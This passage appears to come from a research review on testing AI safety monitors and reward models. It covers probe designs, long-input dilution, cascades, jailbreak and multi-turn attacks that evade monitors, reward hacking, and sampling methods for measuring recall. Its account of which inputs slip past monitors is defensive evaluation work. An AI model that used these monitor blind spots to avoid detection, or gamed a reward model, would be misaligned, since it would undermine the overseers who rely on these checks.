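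| 100,000 tokens | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 tokens | 90,000 | 59% |

A false-positive rate of 1% on the longest documents would require each window to misfire only about once in 9 million times. These figures are rough because errors in a real document tend to cluster, but a threshold that works well on short prompts can still be much too low for long ones.

The choice between the maximum and the mean matters less at moderate lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of detecting false statements in AI-written answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. The maximum worked better than the mean on one language model and equally well on another.

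### The Gemini experiment

Kramár and colleagues measured both problems on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from halfway through the model. They trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. Cybersecurity experts had collected and labeled the attacks, which were requests for help with hacking.

The researchers deliberately made the validation and test data different from the training data. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product and the harmless validation and test prompts from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding, while all of the test prompts did. The main training set and the validation data used to set the thresholds contained no long inputs. For the test, they combined short harmful and harmless requests with large amounts of public code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

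Each threshold was set using a weighted average of error rates, Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard-benign prompts (here, innocent questions about security). One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short traffic flagged | Long traffic flagged |
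|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Maximum-based probe | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

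The linear probe with mean pooling caught 86% of short attacks but fewer than 1% of long ones. The attention probe was only a little better on long attacks. It missed most of them and raised no false alarms on long traffic, as we would expect from dilution, although the paper at one point describes attention probes as flagging too much on long inputs.

The maximum-based probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. If the probe misfired on each token independently, an error rate of about one token in 500,000 would be enough to produce that many false alarms. The probe adds up the highest token scores from 20 "heads", each with its own learned weights. A version with fewer heads flagged only 7.76% of long traffic, but maximum-based designs varied a lot between training runs, so the number of heads may not explain the whole difference.

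### Changing the pooling

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of single odd tokens, and the window is too short for the rest of the document to dilute a harmful passage. The probe didn't need long training examples, and it took about as little compute to run as the others.

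It flagged some harmless long inputs, while the ordinary attention probe flagged none. A developer could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the same design flagged 0.37% of long traffic but missed 9.96% of long attacks.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, also searched through about 2,500 probe designs. It started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that use maximums. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long traffic. But the search used some long inputs to score its candidates, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can learn to handle long inputs from short ones alone.

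The ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design, including the new ones, on a set of public classification tasks where the training and test data came from the same source. A developer whose inputs are all about the same length may have no reason to replace the ordinary probe.

### Training on long inputs

Adding long examples to the training data fixed most of the attention probe's problem without changing its design. Its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, and it flagged 1.17% of long traffic. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory and the system has to keep moving them in and out. A probe is also tied to one version of a language model, as Duan points out, so a developer might have to repeat this training after an update.

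In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on long inputs from the start. They used 52,387 conversations with AI agents, with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. Their main probe is recurrent, meaning that it updates a small memory with every token, so it can carry information forward without averaging over the whole conversation.

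They also changed the labels. A language model divided each conversation into passages, and separate calls to a language model labeled each passage harmful or harmless. Among otherwise identical probes, those trained on passage labels were much better at locating the harm than those trained on one label per conversation, but slightly worse at telling which conversations contained harm. The best kind of label therefore depends on whether the developer wants to stop a reply partway through or review whole conversations.

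The table shows results with thresholds chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in the validation data.

| Probe | Harmful conversations caught | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 80.2% | 65.0% | 1.6% |
| Attention | 71.0% | 43.4% | 1.7% |
| No memory, one token at a time | 75.7% | 50.3% | 1.4% |

Accuracy still fell as the amount of text before a passage grew, both for probes and for language models doing the same job. Only 29 test conversations reached the longest category, and their content differed too, so length may not be the cause. At the same thresholds, the recurrent probe also caught a smaller share of the harmful conversations from deployment (72.7%) than of those the researchers had generated for the study (92.1%).

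The probes raised few false alarms on ordinary programming work. With a looser threshold, chosen to flag 5% of the validation conversations, the recurrent probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and the attention probe flagged 1.62%. Some of these sessions were as long as a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues chose their thresholds using whole conversations, so the thresholds accounted for the many chances of a false alarm in each conversation.

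### Sending uncertain inputs to a language model

A cascade, such as the one that monitors Claude, runs a monitor that needs little compute on everything and one that needs more on the cases the first can't resolve. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes work well as a first stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's internal traffic, with probes first and then review by a language model.

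Kramár and colleagues' cascade allows a prompt if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above an upper one. If the score falls between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides. One version of the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The most accurate version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The researchers used the test data to pick the best versions, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

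The savings also depend on how long the uncertain prompts are. A language model has to read each prompt in full, so if most of the uncertain ones were very long, 8% of prompts could account for much more than 8% of the cost.

A cascade can't make up for a first stage that dilutes the signal of harm. In the earlier example, the long document scores almost the same with the harmful request as without it. To send the harmful version to the language model, the developer would have to send nearly every harmless long document too.

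The language model in the second stage may also have trouble with length. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not miss a larger share of long attacks than of short ones, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors on conversations of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them lost up to 39 points and ended up barely better than chance, while the other five stayed level or improved. The models' results on short conversations did not predict which would fail, so a developer has to test the second stage on long inputs as well.

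### Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks

Monitors that could handle long inputs still had other problems. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, attacks combined with published jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
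|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Rolling-window probe | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 29.34% | 4.92% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The rolling-window probe was no better than the ordinary attention probe on jailbreaks and hardly better on rewritten attacks. It caught more of the multi-turn attacks but also flagged more of the harmless conversations, so some of the gain may come from flagging more conversations of both kinds. An extreme case is the linear probe that keeps its highest moving average, which caught nearly all of the multi-turn attacks but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

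The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. The long attacks were also a fairly simple test, because each contained a complete harmful request that would have been just as recognizable on its own. A probe that finds such a request in a lot of code might still miss harm that is spread across a conversation.

### How certain the Gemini results are

The difference between averaging and the newer designs is far too large to be chance, but the ranking among the newer designs is still uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the run that did best on the validation data. They resampled those runs to estimate how often one design would beat another. The rolling-window probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time but beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time.

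The error bars for probes show how much the result might change with another 100 training runs, while those for language models reflect the limited number of test prompts. The probes' error bars therefore leave out the uncertainty from the size of the test set, which can be considerable. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling-window probe would have missed 7, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. The probe also flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations, which seems to be 7 out of 61 and is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 22%.

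The paper also reports a weighted test error of 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, but its stated weights and published error rates give about 4.2%. The published overall scores match a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. With either weight, averaging probes do much worse than the rolling-window probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error of any single monitor but costs more than 10,000 times as much as a probe.

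### Calibrating a robot's monitor on altered inputs

The Gemini probes used thresholds set on short prompts, although they would also have to judge long ones. A developer could instead include altered inputs in the data used to set the threshold. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that predict whether a robot is about to fail at a task.

The robots run on models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. At each moment, a probe reads the model's activations and estimates the risk that the attempt will fail. The monitor raises an alarm if the risk goes above a threshold that changes over time,

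δ_t = μ_t + q,

where μ_t is the typical risk score at time t in successful attempts, and q is a margin that shrinks as the operator accepts more false alarms. If a cluttered table raises the risk scores of successful attempts too, a threshold based on tidy tables will cause too many alarms.

The researchers altered ordinary tasks by adding distracting objects or rewording the instructions, and had the robots attempt them again. They used the new attempts to train the probe, to set the threshold (calibration), or both. They then tested the monitors under other changes, such as new objects and different lighting. The table shows F1 for detecting failures, averaged over a range of margins.

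| Robot model | Always predicting failure | No altered attempts | Altered attempts in calibration | Altered attempts in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Calibrating on altered attempts always improved F1, but by no more than 0.04. Training on them helped more in all four cases. Despite the improvement, no version of the monitor was useful for π0 on the real robot, because every version did worse than always predicting failure.

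The paper also reports larger gains in the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), but it measures the area under only part of the curve. Always predicting failure therefore gets a score of 0 instead of the usual 0.5, and the values aren't comparable with AUROC reported elsewhere. Some of the gain from calibration may come only from the new thresholds covering more of the curve.

The real-robot results also come from very few attempts. For π0, the original calibration data contained 14 successful attempts, and the altered tasks added 9 more. Only successful attempts are used to set the threshold, so some of the benefit could come from having more data rather than from the alterations.

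When the researchers pooled a wider set of alterations that included changes in lighting and surface texture, the monitors generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. Rajaprakash and colleagues also warn that accuracy may still fall under changes that the altered attempts don't represent.

Calibration can help with long inputs only if the pooled score still separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. A higher threshold for long inputs might reduce the false alarms of a maximum-based probe, though Kramár and colleagues don't report trying one. It wouldn't help a probe that averages its scores if the averaging has already diluted the signal of harm.

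## Do reward models stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs?

Reward models also lose accuracy when the wording, prompts or users' preferences change. Training a language model on their scores can add to the problem, because the trained model may write responses unlike any the reward model learned from.

### Training on pairs

For each pair of a chosen and a rejected response, training adjusts the reward model to minimize

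loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

where the expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap of 0.5 implies a 62% probability of that choice, and the loss is 0.47. If training widens the gap to 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

Only the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses matters, so adding 10 points to both would change nothing. Because a score of 1.2 means little on its own, researchers usually measure accuracy on pairs of responses, where guessing gives 50%. This measure ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

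### Why the inputs shift during training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a language model trained to get high scores from a reward model may begin to write responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. The reward model may misjudge these responses even if it was accurate on held-out pairs. If the reward model overrates long or repetitive answers, the language model learns to write more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

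Best-of-N sampling can cause a similar problem without further training. Suppose one response in 100 has a quirk that the reward model greatly overrates. Only about 2% of random test pairs would include one, so pair accuracy would barely drop. But among 64 responses to a single prompt, at least one would have the quirk 47% of the time, and the system would probably pick it.

### Rewritten inputs

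*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to examples from RewardBench, a widely used older benchmark, and tests ten reward models on the results. Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or irrelevant text. Ten imitate noise in real inputs, including typing errors, paraphrases and speech-recognition mistakes. The other nine target code, math or safety prompts. Most of the changes preserve meaning, and nearly all should not affect which response is better.

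The table shows pair accuracy before and after six of the changes. The first three models score each response separately, while Skywork-Critic reads both and picks one.

| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Reward, 27B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| A typing error in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
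| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (math) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The last change, which is deliberately unfair, adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. Typing errors are more realistic, although the test misspells 30% of words, more than most people do. Larger size did not protect models from typing errors, which lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points and the smaller Skywork model's by 4.

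In RewardBench's math examples, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, three of these four models did much worse, so their original math scores had depended partly on formatting.

The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may have removed some of the flaws that made one response worse than the other. The researchers checked only a few paraphrases by hand, so some apparent errors may be reasonable scores for altered text.

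Still, the original benchmark does not reliably identify the best reward model. Of the seven models that score responses separately, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Training for consistent scores

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They used data with a quality score for each response, so the loss differs from the one for pairs:

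loss = (r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))².

Here s is the score in the data for response y, y′ is the paraphrase, and α, usually 10, sets the weight on consistency. If s is 4 and the model scores the original at 4 and the paraphrase at 3.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. Training will therefore pull the two scores together even though the original score was right.

| Type of example | Standard training: original | Standard training: changed | Consistency training: original | Consistency training: changed |
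|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The researchers report that consistency training roughly halved the loss of accuracy on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original examples. Accuracy on the changed examples rose by only 3.6 points, and it fell on safety examples. The researchers suggest that safety didn't benefit because the training data had no explicit safety examples, but reasoning improved even though the data had no explicit math or code examples either.

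Consistency training also helped in best-of-64 sampling. A language model judge preferred the responses picked by the new reward model to those picked by the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favored a reward model trained on its own wording.

A different method raised accuracy on both the original and the changed examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one quality, such as factual accuracy, became better or worse. The researchers also paired answers with unrelated questions and labeled them as ties, so that the reward model would learn not to prefer an irrelevant answer for its style. In one experiment, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the researchers' own reconstruction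 of reWordBench, leaving a gap of about 17 points between the two.

### New prompts or harder questions?

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. About 70% of the new benchmark's 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Unfamiliar prompts could therefore be one reason for the lower scores, but the test also changed in other ways.

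In most of the new benchmark, the reward model must pick the correct response from four options instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. If a model judges 90% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the correct response above all three wrong ones 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The format alone could therefore lower such a model's score by about 17 points, or by less if its mistakes tend to occur on the same prompts.

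The questions also vary greatly in difficulty. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model scored 91.7% at recognizing on-topic answers but 37.5% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u". Both sets of questions use new human prompts and the one-in-four format, so neither the prompts nor the format can explain the gap. The 20-point drop therefore does not measure distribution shift.

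There is some evidence that developers had tuned their reward models to the old benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for existing models than for models the researchers trained without tuning them to either benchmark.

### When users want different things

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adjust to what different users want. Most benchmarks treat one response as better for everybody, but a lawyer and a teenager may want different explanations of armed robbery. Each of *RMGAP*'s 1,097 items has four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal response, while a request for help with a community workshop calls for the long, casual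 one.

Zhou and Li also had each prompt paraphrased twice and checked whether a reward model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions. They tested 24 reward model configurations, including these three.

| Reward model | Correct on pairs | Correct out of four | Same ranking all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
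| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each response | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best result, 49.27%, is about twice the chance level but still wrong slightly more often than right. Qwen3-235B matched the much smaller Skywork model in accuracy, but its rankings depended far more on how the user phrased the request. Stable rankings don't prove good judgment, since a reward model that ignored the prompt completely would be perfectly consistent. Two other models gave the same ranking across phrasings 56% and 59% of the time but picked the right response only about 30% of the time.

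The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 78.4% on *RewardBench 2*, which mostly uses the same one-in-four format, so the format can't be the main reason for its much lower score here. Matching a response to a particular user seems to be a different skill from recognizing a wrong or off-topic answer. But language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, so results with real users' requests could differ.

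### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a reward model calculates its score also affects how it handles new wording. An explicit reward model takes a language model's internal representation of the whole response and converts it into a score with a weighted sum, much as a linear probe does. An implicit reward model uses the probability that a language model gives to the response:

reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

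where β is a fixed number. If training doubles a response's probability, its reward is 0.69β.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six small language models, on the same 2,000 pairs of general chat responses. The table shows average pair accuracy.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
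| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, translated into French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Math, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Math, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models were more accurate on every version of the chat test, but their accuracy didn't fall any less when the wording changed. Both kinds lost between 6 and 7 points after paraphrasing, and after translation into French the explicit models lost 11 points and the implicit ones 3. The implicit models were already less accurate on the original test, which Razin and colleagues also attribute to wording, since even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses.

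A second experiment supports their explanation better. After training on math problems from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored 97% on held-out problems from the same source. On RewardBench's math problems, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, close to guessing. The answer's format reveals which solution is correct in these problems, so the explicit models' score may partly reflect formatting.

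The clearest test used very short answers. The researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over disagreement, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". Both kinds learned this perfectly. With new phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward not really", the explicit models still preferred agreement every time, but the implicit ones did so only about 2% of the time.

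This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 100%. Suppose training raises "yes" from 40% to 80% and "certainly" falls from 20% to 5%. The reward is then +0.69β for "yes" and −1.39β for "certainly", although the two words mean nearly the same thing. In sentences that express disagreement, training lowers the probability of "no", which can raise the probability of "not really". An explicit model avoids this problem if its internal representations of "yes" and "certainly" are similar.

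Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognized correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs but never produced one. Implicit models can therefore learn to judge answers they can't write, so this explanation doesn't account for the gap.

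The implicit models' advantage on code and on one of the math tests remains unexplained. A developer who expects new subjects as well as new wording can't assume explicit models will always be better.

### Does pair accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

A reward model's benchmark score often predicts how well it will perform in best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

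The link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker in training. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but decent reward models, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced similarly good language models.

Results fell more sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the language model being trained, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. For this reason, some of the top-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe and apply it to their own model and prompts, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

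Reward models with similar accuracy can have opposite effects on the language models trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that performed about equally well on three benchmarks. A language model trained with one kept improving. A language model trained with the other also earned increasing reward, but its average performance on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

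One reason is that pair accuracy counts every mistake equally. Misranking two bad responses matters little if the language model rarely writes either, while overrating a common flaw can spoil a training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful in training. Its proposed measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test, which uses individual users' preferences, predicts results in best-of-N sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

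The size of the scores matters too, because reinforcement learning uses them directly. Wu and colleagues found that some harmless changes to the text shifted the scores a lot without changing the ranking. Pair accuracy doesn't measure these shifts, but they could make training unstable.

A more direct check is to measure the reward's accuracy on responses that the language model writes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked the rewards for 25,600 responses per training run against an answer key that the reward model never saw. The new reward's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional one built on the same model. The new reward's average never rose above the true share of correct answers, so there was no sign of reward hacking. A reward can therefore stay accurate while the language model changes, at least for a small model answering questions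 with known answers. Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so the same check would require someone to judge new responses as training goes on.

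## How can a monitor be tested under deployment conditions?

The most informative test is to run the monitor on a random sample of deployment traffic, at the threshold it will have in deployment. Nearly all of the sample will be harmless, so it gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate (FPR) but a poor estimate of recall. To measure recall, the developer has to add harmful cases and search the traffic for real ones the monitor missed.

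### Building the test

Suppose a company plans to add a prompt classifier to a coding assistant to catch requests for malware. The company starts by describing the traffic it expects, including the languages people write in, the length of their inputs, and how often they paste in whole files.

It then draws a random sample from its logs, or from those of a similar product. The sample should span several weeks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. The rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than they changed when a new model replaced it, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

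A real request for malware may sit in the middle of a long file, arrive in the fifth turn of a conversation or contain typing errors, so the test's harmful cases should include examples of each. If the company takes cases from public datasets, it should keep at least one whole dataset out of development, as in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests. For a detector of AI-made images, developers can collect fakes that people shared during news events, as WildAIGC-Bench does. Harmless cases that look harmful, such as those in PIDS-Bench, are also useful, but the company should calculate the FPR on them separately.

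Artificial cases can differ from real ones in ways that are easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or as tests. It classified as tests 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations and 5.4% of real conversations, apparently because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A company could run the same check on the artificial cases it adds. Harmful content would itself be a clue that a case is artificial, so the company should also put harmless requests in the same format and test whether a model can distinguish them from ordinary traffic.

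The company should choose the threshold on separate data and write down what counts as a flag before it looks at any results. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), one configuration could refer a request to a human reviewer instead of deciding. When referrals counted as flags, the run had a false positive rate of 11.70% and a recall of 94.77%. When they did not, the same run had a false positive rate of 1.51% and a recall of 0.80%. Neither pair of figures shows that 68.5% of all traffic went to a reviewer.

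A monitor's other settings also need to be chosen on data that isn't used to score it. Cunningham and colleagues used the same jailbreak data to choose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers and to score the pairs, which probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. The effect is likely small for pairs that include a probe, since equal weights worked almost as well.

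The company can then misspell, translate or lengthen the items to test whether the monitor still classifies them correctly. It should alter harmless and harmful items in the same way, as in Shill and Nandi's two-sided tests of text detectors, and have someone check that the labels are still correct after the changes.

Finally, the company reports FPR and recall for each group of inputs, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 2% of harmless requests are in Hindi and the monitor flags 3% of them, those flags add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall FPR. A random sample of 3,000 harmless requests would contain about 60 in Hindi, and the monitor would have a 16% chance of flagging none of them. The company should therefore include extra Hindi requests and reduce their weight when it calculates the overall rate.

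The test also has to cover what happens after the monitor produces a score. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a language model that graded an agent taking orders for a coffee brand. The grader noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the quality gate passed all 220 because only crashes and a few fixed rules could make a conversation fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a software bug that let people receive up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it.

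### How many harmless items are enough?

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in deployment. If its true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms on n harmless items is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the FPR at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 items the bound is 0.1%, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05.

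| Harmless items, with no false alarms | Upper bound on FPR | False alarms per million harmless items, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One false alarm among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The made-up monitor needed an FPR of 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct, and confirming that rate would take about 33,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

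The rule assumes that the items are independent. A sample of 3,000 messages from 50 customers contains less information than a sample of 3,000 messages from different people, and so does a sample made by altering 300 messages in ten ways each.

Measuring the false positive rate on random traffic takes little labeling. Almost all the items are harmless, so people need to read only the flagged ones and divide the number of false alarms by the sample size.

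### Searching for missed harm

Measuring recall takes more labels, because the harmful requests a monitor misses are among the many it does not flag. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, people have to label 100,000 random requests to find about 10 harmful ones. If the monitor caught 9 of those 10, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall, a standard range for proportions from small samples, would be about 60% to 98%. By Berlin's rule for sample sizes, estimating the number of harmful requests to within 20% would take about a million labels.

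Added cases give a narrower range for recall with much less work. If the monitor catches 180 of 200 added cases, its recall on cases like those is between 85% and 93%. The range doesn't apply to kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

Labelers can find more harmful requests by reading a larger share of the high-scoring ones. That oversampling would exaggerate how common harm is, so the developer multiplies the number of harmful requests found in each score group by the number of requests that each labeled one represents. Here is an invented example with a million requests, 20,000 labels and typical results.

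| Score | Requests | Labeled | Weight | Harmful items found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Just below it | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Low | 950,000 | 5,000 | 190 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 80/(80 + 16), or 83%. A random sample of the same size would have contained only about two harmful requests.

The estimate is weakest in the bottom row. By the rule of three, finding no harmful requests among 5,000 low-scoring ones is compatible with a rate of up to 0.06%, or 570 harmful requests among the 950,000. Recall could then be as low as 12%. If the labelers had found a single harmful request there, it would have counted as 190, and the estimated recall would have dropped to 28%. The method is right on average, but with so few labels in the largest group, one request can change the estimate greatly.

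Monitors give some harmful items low scores, as Biswas found with prompt-injection detectors, so it helps to use another signal, such as user reports or the scores of a differently designed monitor, to choose some of the items for labeling. Harmful items that score low on every signal will still usually go undetected.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. A simple keyword filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, though its overall accuracy was nearly 95%. To estimate how many it had missed, the researchers scored the comments it hadn't flagged with a separate classifier and sampled from each range of scores. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier would make the method less efficient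 but would not bias the estimate, because people supply the final labels. About 4% of the unflagged comments were toxic, so harm was far easier to find than it would be at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling takes the idea further by giving each item its own chance of selection. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine it with separate groups:

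estimated error rate = Σ_j w_j × (average of z × p/q over the labeled items in group j).

Here w_j is the group's share of the traffic, and z is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The ratio p/q is the item's chance of being picked under random sampling divided by its actual chance, so an item made three times as likely to be picked counts a third as much.

On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate as precisely as about 900 random ones. The gains were smaller on most other datasets. On a set of breast cancer cases, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, but the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. These experiments estimated overall error rates, so the gains for recall could differ.

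### Shadow deployment

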